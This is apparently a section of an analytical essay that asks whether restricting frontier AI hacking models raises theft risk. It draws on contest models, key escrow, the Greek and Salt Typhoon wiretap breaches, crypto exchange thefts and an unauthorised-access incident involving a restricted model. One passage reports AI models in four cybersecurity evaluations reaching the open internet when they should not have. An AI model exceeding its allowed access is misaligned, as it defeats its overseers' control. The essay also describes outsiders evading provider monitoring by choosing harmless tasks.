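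An experiment by the research organisation Epoch AI supports Carignan's view. Epoch gave GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the model worked backwards from the fixes to the flaws and built working exploits for six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. An attacker who copied this method would not need a stolen model or a secret flaw, but would still have to get people to visit a malicious website before they updated their browser.

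A reseller depends almost entirely on exclusivity, since few people will pay for something they know they can download for free. Each sale reduces that exclusivity, because the buyer can resell too. A dishonest reseller doesn't need to have the capability. Researchers at the Russian security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University studied the leaked source code of one supposed "hacker AI", according to Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700*. About 200 of its more than 4,000 registered users had paid. They got an open-weight model from the French company Mistral that had been instructed to act like an AI without restrictions and mostly summarised public articles. This is evidence of demand for an unrestricted hacking model, but it doesn't show that anyone had sold a model with restricted access.

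A thief may also steal the flaws a holder has found instead of the model. According to *The Mythos Gate vs the DeepSeek Door* (2026), a commentator's newsletter that draws on Anthropic's figures, over 99% of the flaws Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched that spring. A list of them would have been very valuable to a spy service, but each flaw loses much of its value once the software's users install a fix. A holder can therefore reduce what a thief would gain from the list by patching quickly, which is why the defenders got the model.

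### The comparison with open release

If the alternative to restricting a model is releasing it openly, then without restriction the model would have no value to a thief, because everyone would already have the capability. That wouldn't reduce the danger, since spy services and ransomware gangs would have the model too. The concentration claim is often based on a different comparison, between a restricted model that someone steals and a restricted model that no one steals.

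A spy service that steals a restricted model can do whatever it would have done with an open one, plus any additional harm that exclusivity makes possible. But open release would also have let everyone else who wanted to misuse the model do so. The theft is therefore worse than open release only if the additional harm from exclusivity exceeds all the harm those other people would have done. Because the theft might never happen, the additional harm must be larger still for restriction to be the worse policy.

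The earlier examples show how much more harmful a theft must be for restriction to be worse than openness. The chance of at least one misuse in a year was 63% with a million users, and the chance of theft was 20% for a prize of 100 with a defence of 64. Ignoring misuse by authorised holders, restriction is worse only if the theft does more than about 3.2 times (0.63/0.20) as much harm as misuse under openness. If the holder spends only 25 on defence, the chance of theft rises to 50% and the threshold falls to about 1.3 times. Restriction with poor security could therefore easily be worse than openness, even when restriction with good security is clearly better.

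For ransomware, the expected number of misuses is the better measure. In the same example, it is one a year. To match that expected harm, a theft with a 20% chance of happening must do five times as much harm as a single misuse. If each user is ten times as likely to misuse the capability, the theft must do fifty times as much. The concentration claim is therefore hardest to defend for capabilities that a great many people would misuse if they could.

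### When a stolen copy could be worse

The best reason to think a theft could do so much harm is that defenders would lack the stolen capability. With an open model, the people who maintain a small hospital's software can at least look for the same flaws as their attackers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the research group SaferAI, said this was overstated because a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

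If Papadatos is right, open release reduces the attacker's advantage less than it seems to, because a hospital with nobody to run the model gains little from being allowed to download it. Under tiered access, the hospital still gets fixes from the software maintainers who have the model, so restricting access would mainly harm users of software that no holder maintains.

An attacker who steals access to a restricted model can also gain secrecy. When a developer releases a model openly, defenders can prepare because they know attackers have it. After an undetected theft, defenders may still believe that only trusted organisations have the model. This advantage is greater with stolen weights than with a stolen account, because the provider can see the account's requests.

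A thief who has stolen the weights, rather than hijacked an account, may also publish them. Publication ends exclusivity immediately, which would destroy most of the copy's value to a spy service or a reseller, so the thief who publishes is more likely to be an activist or someone who wants to embarrass the developer. The result is much like open release, except that it comes later and without warning. If defenders used the delay to fix flaws, restriction followed by a leak is probably better than release on the first day. It could be worse if the developer's restrictions had made everyone else complacent, or if an open release would have come with help for defenders. Unless one of these effects is large, a theft that ends in publication mostly cancels the benefit of restriction but does not make restriction worse than openness.

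Two predictions about Mythos show why it matters what the thief does with the model. In April Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, said it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert later argued that if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights in April, the world would have been more or less fine, with more cyberattacks but no sudden change in kind. Wiblin was talking about a capability held by a few hostile actors, while Lambert was talking about one available to everyone. Both could be right if most of the danger comes from exclusivity, which would support the concentration claim.

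Lambert's evidence was that GLM-5.3 had matched Mythos, and that little had changed more than a month after its weights came out. This is a weak test of what would have happened in April, because the holders had spent months using Mythos to find and fix flaws before GLM-5.3 appeared. Restriction may therefore be part of the reason the open model did little damage. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, known as "Black October", followed in late October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his argument but admitted that he was nervous about it.

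### How quickly others catch up

Exclusivity declines as other people get comparable models. Suppose its value falls evenly from 64 to zero over six months. After three months, the value of the whole prize has fallen from 100 to 68, and the chance of theft against a defence of 25 has fallen from 50% to 39%. Once an equally capable open-weight model comes out, the attacker can download that instead, and the restricted one is hardly worth stealing.

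In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that two leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models from 4 to 7 months earlier. AISI's internal tests had found a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

The low end of the range comes from 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill, such as exploiting a flaw in a website. On these, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as two closed models released in February, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model 5 months older. The high end comes from The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in it as a model released almost 7 months earlier. AISI considers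 the simulated networks weaker evidence because it had fewer of them and they had no active defenders.

This kind of lag is the age of a closed model that an open model has already matched, so it doesn't imply that an open model would match Mythos Preview 4 to 7 months after April. AISI warned against reading the result that way because Mythos was an unusually large jump. Later data suggest that catching up took somewhat longer. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's index of cyber capabilities and Mythos Preview 165, and put the lag at 6 to 7 months. They cautioned that some of the scores come from only a few tests. But if the scores are roughly right, the best open model was still a little behind Mythos half a year after Anthropic announced it.

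Positive Technologies and ITMO University gave a wider range of 5 to 13 months for open-weight models to reach comparable results on cyber tasks. Kommersant, which reported the range, doesn't explain how they arrived at it, so the range is more useful as a sign of how uncertain the lag is than as a separate measurement.

An average lag can also hide a large gap on the most dangerous tasks. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on tasks that included 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that the most capable American models turned an average of 20 of the 41 flaws into exploits that let an attacker run any code, the most serious outcome, while Kimi K3 did so with none. On The Last Ones, which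 Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete in April, Kimi K3 succeeded in one attempt out of ten, while the two best closed models succeeded in six and seven. After July, an attacker who could tolerate nine failures in ten attempts might not bother to steal anything, but one who needed a reliable exploit for Chrome would still have had a good reason to.

Restriction may itself slow other developers down. Developers can train a model on a stronger model's outputs (distillation), and an American official has accused Moonshot AI of doing this with Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Fable's safeguards would have kept advanced hacking out of the training data, which would explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 did well on general tests and poorly on exploits. The explanation is plausible, but the test results don't establish it.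 If it is correct, safeguards on the public version make exclusivity last longer. That gives defenders more time to prepare, but it also keeps the restricted version worth stealing for longer. A rival developer would also have a reason to hijack a holder's account, which could supply the outputs that the public version blocks.

For many criminals, an older open model may already be a better choice than a stolen account. It leaves no log with a provider, nobody can withdraw it, and it is cheap. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, a long run on one of its simulated networks cost roughly $85 for the two closed Claude models it used as a comparison, an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. A stolen account is worth the risk of getting caught only if it gives access to a considerably more capable model.

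The best closed models keep improving. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulated network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards switched off, both models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had limited to approved customers in June, never did. Each restricted model therefore loses its exclusivity over time, but the newest one still has it.

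A thief who steals a model's weights has a fixed copy that others will probably match within a year, whereas one who steals an account gets each new model the holder receives until someone notices. An attacker who wants exclusivity for several years would have to keep stealing new weights or stay undetected inside a developer or holder that keeps getting the latest version.

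## Whether attackers go where value is concentrated

The contest model predicts that attackers will try harder if the prize grows while a holder's defence stays the same. Computer scientists made much the same prediction about encryption long before any company restricted access to an AI model. In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper Chip, which would encrypt phone calls but leave a copy of each chip's key with federal agencies, so that police with a warrant could listen in. Engineers call this key escrow. The government eventually dropped the plan, but by 2015 American and British officials were asking for similar access to encrypted messages.

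Fifteen security researchers, many of whom had warned about key escrow in a 1997 report, argued in *Keys Under Doormats* that a store of keys would attract attackers (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015). The company, the police or a third party has to keep the keys, and a thief who steals them will be able to read everyone's messages just as the police can. A spy who wants a million people's messages would otherwise have to find a way into a great many separate devices, but with escrow one break-in could be enough. The researchers pointed to the US Office of Personnel Management, from which hackers had recently stolen background-check files on more than 20 million people.

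Abelson and colleagues also warned that building in access for the police would make systems more complicated and probably introduce flaws that are hard to detect. This problem is separate from concentration because a flaw makes theft easier without increasing what the thief gains.

The Clipper Chip was never widely used, so it can't be used to test the prediction. Phone networks are closer to a test, because many governments require operators to be able to copy a suspect's calls for the police, a function called lawful interception.

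### The tapping of Vodafone Greece

In 2004 and 2005, intruders used this function to listen in on the Greek government. *The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, IEEE Spectrum, 2007) describes how they planted their own software in four of Vodafone Greece's Ericsson exchanges. Their targets included the prime minister, his defence and foreign ministers, senior military and police officials, activists and journalists.

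The exchanges already contained the basic parts of an interception system. To use it, an operator had to pay Ericsson millions of dollars for additional hardware, software and passwords, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Schneier's *Greek Wiretapping Scandal* (2006). Ericsson and Vodafone both said that Vodafone had not done so. The intruders' software switched on the dormant function anyway and hid the fact that it was running. It then sent copies of the calls from about 100 numbers to the intruders' 14 prepaid phones (Schneier, *More on Greek Wiretapping*). Since Vodafone did not have the system that police would normally use to order and record a tap, it had no official list of taps to check the network against.

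The intruders needed considerable skill. Their program had 6,500 lines of code in PLEX, a specialist language for Ericsson's exchanges, according to The Register (2007). Vodafone discovered the program only because it asked Ericsson to find out why text messages were failing to arrive. Vodafone then removed the program instead of monitoring it, and erased log data that might have helped identify the intruders. Greek regulators fined Vodafone €76 million.

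Spinellis reports that in 2007 two of the fifteen researchers, Matt Blaze and Steven Bellovin, already saw the case as evidence that interception functions become inviting targets, and that Bellovin also stressed the importance of logs and procedures.

The case is weaker evidence that attackers go where value is concentrated than it first appears. The prime minister's calls would have passed through Vodafone's exchanges even if Ericsson had never built an interception function, so a spy would have wanted to get into the network anyway. The function saved the intruders from writing all the call-copying software themselves. In terms of the contest model, it made the attack easier more clearly than it raised the prize.

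### Salt Typhoon

A 1994 American law, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, requires phone companies to be able to carry out court-ordered wiretaps. In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into several of these companies and might have reached the systems the companies use for such wiretaps. Microsoft calls the group Salt Typhoon. China has denied involvement.

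The FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency confirmed part of this account in November 2024. They said the hackers had stolen customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. The hackers had also copied some information that law enforcement had requested under court orders. By the end of the year the White House had counted nine affected phone companies.

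The agencies did not say that the hackers had used wiretap equipment to listen to calls, or that they had entered the networks through it. In a joint advisory published in August 2025, American and allied agencies said that the hackers had been getting in mainly through publicly known flaws in network equipment, and that investigators had seen no use of zero-days. By then the FBI was describing a campaign against at least 200 American organisations and targets in some 80 countries. The hackers therefore seem to have wanted much more than the wiretap systems.

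Still, records of court-ordered surveillance are a good example of concentrated value. A list of the phone numbers the FBI is monitoring could show a foreign intelligence service which of its agents are under suspicion. Nobody could assemble such a list by breaking into ordinary customers' phones one at a time. If the hackers took such records, they took something valuable precisely because very few organisations hold it.

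Neither telecoms case includes a comparison with similar companies that had no interception functions, so it is hard to tell how many of the attackers would have targeted these companies anyway.

### Exchanges and personal wallets

Cryptocurrency allows a better comparison because large and small holders have the same asset. Anyone who has the private key to some coins, a long secret number, can spend them. Some owners keep the keys themselves in a personal wallet, while others leave their coins with an exchange, a company that trades coins and stores them for customers. A bitcoin is worth the same in either place, but a large exchange may hold billions of dollars' worth.

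The best-known figures on cryptocurrency theft come from Chainalysis, which sells tools for tracing stolen coins and preventing theft and so benefits when thefts get attention. Asia Times republished its annual analysis, which covers 2025 up to early December. The table compares its figures with those of two other security companies, TRM Labs (reported in The Korea Times' *Hackers steal $6.3 bil. from Binance in record heist*, 2026) and Blockaid (reported in CryptoPotato's *Crypto Hacks Drain $1.1B in First Half of 2026*). Each company counts thefts in its own way. The services in the second row include exchanges and other businesses that hold or handle coins, and their total is all thefts minus those from personal wallets.

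| Period and source | What it covers | Number of thefts | Value stolen | Share of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, Chainalysis | Personal wallets | 158,000 | $713 million | Not given |
| 2025, Chainalysis | Services | Not given | About $2.7 billion | Top three: 69% |
| 2025, TRM Labs | Attacks of all kinds | Nearly 150 | $2.9 billion | Bybit alone: about half |
| First half of 2026, Blockaid | Attacks of all kinds | 212 | $1.1 billion | Top four: 64% |

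The average theft from a personal wallet was about $4,500. TRM Labs' figures imply an average of about $19 million for the attacks it counted, over 4,000 times as much. Losses were also very uneven. Chainalysis found that the largest theft of 2025 was more than 1,000 times the size of the median one, and Global Ledger attributes 63.9% of losses in the first half of 2026 to three incidents.

Thieves naturally get more from a large holder than a small one, so better evidence that they seek out concentrated value comes from comparing which attackers hit which holders. According to Chainalysis, thefts by North Korean hackers between 2022 and 2025 were mostly in the highest ranges of value, while other hackers' thefts were spread more evenly across all sizes. In 2025 North Korean hackers stole at least $2.02 billion, 51% more than the year before, in far fewer known attacks. The Record reports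 that they took 76% of the value stolen from services.

They also put a lot of effort into a single target. Chainalysis describes North Koreans getting jobs as IT workers inside crypto companies to obtain privileged access. More recently, they have posed as recruiters for well-known crypto and AI companies and used fake technical interviews to collect applicants' logins to their current employers' systems. Such a scheme takes weeks of work and may fail, so it would make little sense against someone with $4,500. This fits the contest model's prediction that effort rises with the prize.

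Attackers choose among individuals in a similar way. In the first half of 2026, thieves took an estimated $30 million by kidnapping cryptocurrency owners, invading their homes or otherwise threatening them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Violent Physical Crypto Thefts Surge to $30m in Losses* (2026). France had by far the most attacks. Chainalysis suggested that this might be because a French tax official had stolen and sold a list of wealthy owners, with their addresses and holdings. If so, publishing the names of people who hold something valuable can be dangerous in itself. Anthropic named eleven of its partners when it announced Glasswing, though a thief could probably have guessed most of them.

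However, more money does not always bring more theft. Decentralised finance services let people trade and lend coins through programs on a blockchain (a shared public record of transactions) instead of through a company's staff. Between 2020 and 2023, the value of deposits in these services and the losses from hacks rose and fell together. In 2024 and 2025, deposits recovered but losses stayed low. Chainalysis suggests that security may have improved or that thieves may have moved to exchanges and personal wallets. If security did improve, that would support the idea that defences can keep up as the amount at stake grows.

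After two years of low losses, hackers took $292 million from KelpDAO and $285 million from Drift, two services of this kind, in April 2026. Blockaid linked both thefts to North Korea. The earlier low losses evidently did not mean that the largest services were safe from the best attackers.

### Bybit and Binance

The Bybit theft of February 2025 shows how much effort a capable attacker will put into robbing one holder. Bybit, a large cryptocurrency exchange, kept most of its Ether in a cold wallet, one whose keys stay off the internet. Several people had to approve each transfer, using software from another company, SafeWallet. The hackers compromised a SafeWallet developer's computer and altered the web page on which Bybit's staff reviewed transfers. The staff approved what looked like a routine transfer, which gave the hackers control of the wallet. The hackers emptied it of about $1.5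 billion, and the FBI blamed a North Korean group that it calls TraderTraitor.

Many organisations besides Bybit used SafeWallet, but investigators whom Bybit hired found that the malicious code activated only for transactions from Bybit's wallet and one other address, which probably belonged to the hackers. The hackers had broken into a supplier with many customers and used that access against one of the richest. They may also have limited the attack to avoid early detection, but this is still a clear example of attackers choosing a target for its value.

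In late October 2026 hackers took about four times as much from Binance, the world's largest exchange. The Korea Times reports that most of the theft happened within about 20 minutes. According to The National's *How a $6 billion hack became the world's biggest crypto theft* (2026), Binance preliminarily found that the attacker had compromised an engineer's laptop, used it to reach an internal service and submitted unauthorised withdrawals from wallets connected to the internet. Binance found no evidence that the wallets' private keys had leaked. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the FBI and the Secret Service blamed the same North Korean group as in the Bybit case.

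Binance's $6.3 billion figure is an estimate of the hack's impact, not a confirmed amount stolen, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Binance hit by record USD 6.3 billion hack*. Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) gives a slightly higher figure. Binance said partners had helped it freeze about $3 billion and that it would cover the losses itself.

Records measured in dollars also depend on the price of coins. Mt. Gox, an early exchange, reported losing about 850,000 bitcoin in 2014, then worth at most $500 million. At the price bitcoin fell to after the Binance theft, they would be worth about $65 billion.

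Some of the coins stolen from Binance were stablecoins, which are tied to the dollar and which their issuers can freeze. According to Chainalysis, the attacker swapped $325 million in stablecoins for $285 million in Ether, accepting a loss of about 12% to hold a currency that nobody can freeze. Someone who hijacks a holder's AI account has a similar reason to hurry, because they keep any exploits they obtain before the account is closed.

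### Whether concentration increases total losses

These cases are good evidence that concentrated value attracts capable attackers. Critics of restricted access also need to show that concentration increases the total loss, because a holder can attract the best attackers and still lose less than would be lost if the same value were spread across many holders.

The contest model shows why the second claim doesn't follow from the first. Suppose one exchange holds coins worth 100 and spends 25 on defence. A thief succeeds half the time, so the expected loss is 50. Now suppose a hundred people hold coins worth 1 each and each spends 0.25 on defence. The ratio of defence to prize is unchanged, so a thief who attacks all of them again succeeds half the time, and the expected loss is still 50. Concentration doesn't raise the expected loss, but it makes the outcome more extreme, because the exchange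 will lose everything or nothing while the hundred owners will together lose about half if the thefts are independent.

Fixed costs can make concentration riskier. If every theft costs the attacker an additional 0.5 to prepare, robbing the exchange is still worthwhile, but robbing one small owner isn't, because the expected profit before that cost is only 0.25. But a large holder may get better security for the same money, since one team of experts can guard the whole vault. If the exchange's 25 bought as much protection as 64 spent by scattered owners, the chance of theft would fall to 20% and the expected loss to 20.

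The figures don't show which effect is stronger. Thieves took $1.5 billion from personal wallets in 2024, which Chainalysis puts at 44% of all losses, and $713 million, or about 20%, in 2025. These numbers imply that total losses were about $3.4 billion in both years, even though large thefts made up a much bigger share in 2025. In 2026, thieves had taken between $2.35 billion and $2.68 billion before the Binance theft, which more than tripled the year's losses. Because one theft can change a year's total that much, a comparison of two years is weak evidence of the long-run average.

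A fair test would compare losses per dollar held. Binance lost about 4% of the $162.8 billion it reported holding in its 2025 annual report, but it had just suffered the record theft, so the average for all exchanges must be lower. For personal wallets, Chainalysis publishes the number of victims per 100,000 active wallets, which doesn't show what fraction of the money thieves took.

The number of thefts is also uncertain. Someone who loses $4,500 may tell nobody, while a big exchange draws attention when it stops withdrawals. Chainalysis says its figures for personal wallets are lower bounds. Failed attacks on large holders are even harder to count. In September 2025 an attacker tricked a user of Venus, a lending service, into handing over control of an account worth $13 million. A monitoring system sold by Chainalysis had raised an alarm 18 hours before the attack, and Venus paused its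 service within 20 minutes of the attack and recovered the money. The case is public partly because it advertises Chainalysis's system. Exchanges presumably stop many other attacks without announcing them, so the list of successful thefts makes large holders look easier to rob than they are.

Spreading coins among more owners doesn't always spread the risk either. When hackers broke the Coldcard, a device that stores the keys to its owner's bitcoin, users lost $89 million, according to Infosecurity Magazine. They all relied on the same product, even though they had no exchange in common.

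A thief can copy an AI model, unlike cryptocurrency. When coins are stolen from Binance, they are gone, so the exchange finds out, and the thief can spend them only once. Someone who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, which makes the theft easier to miss, and can sell the copy to several buyers. If a hundred people hold equal shares of some coins, a thief who robs one of them gets a hundredth of the total. But if a hundred organisations have the same access to a restricted model, hijacking one account gives a thief that access, and hijacking the other ninety-nine would add little except more usage.

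## How the number of holders changes the chance of a leak

If a hundred holders each have the whole secret, one careless holder can leak it however careful the other ninety-nine are. The economist Jack Hirshleifer analysed problems of this kind in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983). In his example, each resident of a low-lying island builds the sea wall along their own land. The sea comes in at the lowest point, so everyone is only as protected as the resident with the lowest wall, and a neighbour who builds higher gains nothing.

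The economist Hal Varian applied the idea to computer systems in *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004). Adding people makes a system more reliable if its reliability depends on everyone's combined effort, but less reliable if it depends on whoever makes the least effort. In the second case, the person with the least to gain from security relative to its cost determines how reliable the system is. A nonprofit that maintains one widely used program has far less money for security than JPMorganChase, but a thief who hijacks either one's Mythos account gets much the same model.

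Even equally careful holders will sometimes be unlucky. Suppose each of *n* holders independently has a probability *q* of leaking the secret in a given year, whether through theft, an insider or a mistake. The chance of at least one leak is then

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ,

which has the same form as the earlier formula for misuse. If *q* is 1%, the chance of a leak is 1% with one holder, about 33% with forty and about 87% with 200. Time has the same effect as numbers, so forty holders who keep a secret for three years have about a 70% chance of losing it. Nobody has measured *q* for AI models, so these figures are only illustrations.

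The formula fits stolen accounts better than stolen weights, which customers with hosted access never have.

### Counting people, accounts and suppliers

The number of people with access may be a better measure of the chance of a leak than the number of companies. A leak usually starts with a person who misuses a login or loses control of it, and a large company can have hundreds of people with logins. In *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, said that although Anthropic had chosen only about 40 companies for Mythos Preview, thousands of people at those companies probably had access.

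Suppose each person with access has a 0.1% chance of leaking in a year. Forty companies with ten users each then have about a 33% chance of at least one leak. If the same forty companies have fifty users each, the chance is about 86%. This is a good reason for Anthropic to cap users as well as organisations. On the same assumption, an organisation that fills its 75 places at the Red Team level has about a 7% chance of leaking, and one that fills 25 places at the Specialized level has about a 2.5% chance.

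Some people with access don't appear on any customer list. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that outside cyber evaluators and some early-access partners work with models whose safeguards the company has reduced. Software can also have access. When Anthropic tightened its security in the spring, it cut the number of both human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data.

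The number of holders can also grow without anyone approving a new one. A taskforce at RUSI, a British defence think tank, consulted 39 experts on the risks of giving outside evaluators access to advanced models. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven kinds of risk identified through this work. One is access persistence, where someone can still use a model after their reason for using it has ended. An organisation that runs three short projects with different staff, and never closes the old accounts, has three times as many people who could leak. The taskforce therefore favours access that expires.

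The formula assumes that holders leak independently, which isn't true if they share a supplier. Suppose forty holders each have their own 1% risk, and they all use a login service that has a 5% chance of being broken into. The shared service raises the chance of at least one leak only from 33% to 36%, but a break-in there would compromise all forty holders at once. A developer can close one hijacked account with little disruption, but closing all forty would stop the defensive work that justified giving the holders access.

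A shared supplier can also make a secret safer. If a thief could reach the model only by breaking into one well-guarded host, and that host had a 1% chance of being breached, the risk of theft would be 1% however many customers used it. Hosted access limits the risk to the weights in this way, but not the risk to logins.

A common cause also makes past incidents harder to interpret. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and identified four cybersecurity evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet when they shouldn't have. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the same outside partner had built all four evaluations. These incidents did not involve theft, but anyone who treated them as independent would conclude that Anthropic's partners are careless in general, when the evidence concerns only one of them.

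### Dividing a defence among more holders

The formula with *q* treats each holder's risk as fixed, but attackers respond to what they can gain and how hard it is to get. In the contest model, an attacker who chooses the best level of effort succeeds with probability 1 − √(*d*/*V*), where *d* is the holder's defence and *V* is the value of the prize.

Suppose *n* holders equally share a total defence of 64 to protect a prize of 100. A single holder has the full 64, and an attack succeeds 20% of the time. With four holders, each has 16, and an attack on one of them succeeds 60% of the time. With sixteen holders, each has 4, and an attack on one of them succeeds 80% of the time.

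This assumes that the attacker picks one holder and ignores the rest. Since one copy is enough, it may pay to try them all. If the attacker puts effort *a* into each of the *n* holders at the same time, every attempt fails with probability (*d*/(*a* + *d*))ⁿ. The expected profit is

*V* × [1 − (*d*/(*a* + *d*))ⁿ] − *n* × *a*.

Setting the derivative to zero gives (*a* + *d*)ⁿ⁺¹ = *Vd*ⁿ. The chance that every attempt fails is then *d*/*V* raised to the power *n*/(*n* + 1). With one holder, this is the square root of *d*/*V*, as in the original model. As the number of holders grows, the exponent approaches 1, and because *d*/*V* is less than 1, the attacker's chance of success rises.

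So far, the prize has been 100 however many holders there are. Critics of restriction would object that a capability loses value to a thief as more organisations get it. In the last two columns of the table, the prize is therefore 100 divided by the number of holders, which gives 25 with four holders and 6.25 with sixteen.

| Holders | Prize stays at 100, attack on one | Prize stays at 100, attack on all | Prize falls in proportion, attack on one | Prize falls in proportion, attack on all |
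|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 60% | 77% | 20% | 30% |
| 16 | 80% | 95% | 20% | 34% |

If the prize falls in proportion to the defence per holder, each holder's risk stays at 20%. So concentration raises the risk of theft from a given holder only if the prize grows faster than the defence per holder as holders become fewer. It raises the risk for the group as a whole only if the prize grows faster still, because fewer holders also means fewer targets.

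But total defence can grow with the number of holders, because a new holder usually brings its own security staff, and this can reverse the result. Suppose each holder spends 25 on defence, and the prize consists of 36 for usefulness, which stays constant, and 64 for exclusivity, which is divided by the number of holders. An attacker who tries every holder then succeeds 50% of the time with one holder, 44% with four and 36% with sixteen, so concentration does raise the risk of theft. But if the prize stays at 100, the same calculation gives 50%, 67% and 73%, and having fewer holders is safer.

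When each holder pays for its own security, the effect of adding holders on the chance of a leak therefore depends on how quickly exclusivity falls. For Mythos, exclusivity probably didn't fall in proportion to the number of holders, because going from 50 organisations to 200 still leaves almost everyone else without the model. But the organisations Anthropic chose write software that many others use, so one new holder can remove more of a thief's advantage than its share of the list suggests.

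These calculations are illustrations too. They assume equal holders, independent attempts, and an attacker who knows how strong each defence is. They also ignore the savings a single holder may make by guarding everything in one place. Perhaps the most serious limit is that the model assumes attackers must break through a defence, while an insider with a valid login is already past most of it.

### Outsiders inside Mythos Preview

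A small group of outsiders got into Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg reported the breach two weeks later. The group's members belonged to a private Discord channel where they gathered information about unreleased AI models, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. At least one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor.

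The group combined this person's access with information that had leaked from Mercor, a startup that helps AI companies train their models. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that hackers had got into Mercor through a compromised open-source tool called LiteLLM. A security failure at one supplier therefore made it easier to misuse access at another. IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) describes the group's techniques as ordinary and well known.

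Bloomberg based its account on a person familiar with the matter, documents, screenshots and a live demonstration of the model, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. This is good evidence that the group had access. The evidence for what the group did with the model is weaker, because it came mostly from the source, who said the group had used the model regularly but not for cybersecurity. One reported use was building simple websites. According to Tom's Hardware, the group chose harmless tasks so that Anthropic wouldn't notice, which suggests caution as much as good intentions. The source also claimed the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*.

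Anthropic at first said only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment, and that it had no evidence of any effect on its own systems. VKTR noted that the company had not confirmed how the group got in, whether it still had access, or whether it had used the model's offensive capabilities.

Anthropic's risk report, which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) dates to 14 August, gave more details. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic received an outside tip in April and confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to get an API key. (Data labellers rate or annotate material that developers use to train and test models.) The contractors could use Mythos Preview for about two weeks with the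 filters that block dangerous biology requests off. This is probably the incident Bloomberg had reported, because both accounts involve contractors and a period of about two weeks in April.

Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and said that nobody had taken model weights, reached customer data or breached its core networks. That is a much better outcome than a stolen copy, but a fast response matters less if an outsider has to tell the company about the problem. Monitoring may not help much in such a case, since a user who asks for simple websites looks much like any other user. The missing biology filters also made the access more dangerous than most press coverage in April assumed, since that coverage was mainly about hacking.

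### Too many holders or too few

Lindner thought Anthropic had let in too many people. "The more they add to this elite group," he told Quiroz-Gutierrez, the more likely it was that someone unsuitable would get access. He also inferred that if a random Discord group had got in, China must have done so already. No public evidence supports this, but a spy service could presumably recruit a contractor too, and would have a stronger motive than curiosity.

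The formula with *q* supports Lindner's general point, but the April incident is a poor example of it. According to published accounts, the group got in through a vendor that worked for Anthropic, not through one of the companies Anthropic had chosen to receive the model. If Anthropic had cut its list of partners from fifty to five, the vendor's staff would still have had access. To prevent the incident by limiting numbers, Anthropic would have had to let fewer contractors reach the model.

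Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* suggests that if outsiders can get a restricted model anyway, the restriction mostly holds back defenders who follow the rules. Axios had reported that CISA, the American agency responsible for protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks, did not have Mythos, although the National Security Agency was already using it.

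Giving CISA access wouldn't have kept the Discord group out. It might have reduced the harm if the group had been hostile, since the agency could have looked for the same flaws. The two readings concern different things, the chance of a leak and the damage a leak does, so both could be right.

The incident also gives the concentration claim some direct support. People who collect access to unreleased models have no reason to break into a public one, so the restriction gave this group its motive. But they appear to have been hobbyists who built websites, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how hard a ransomware gang or a spy service would try.

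### The dispute over a longer list

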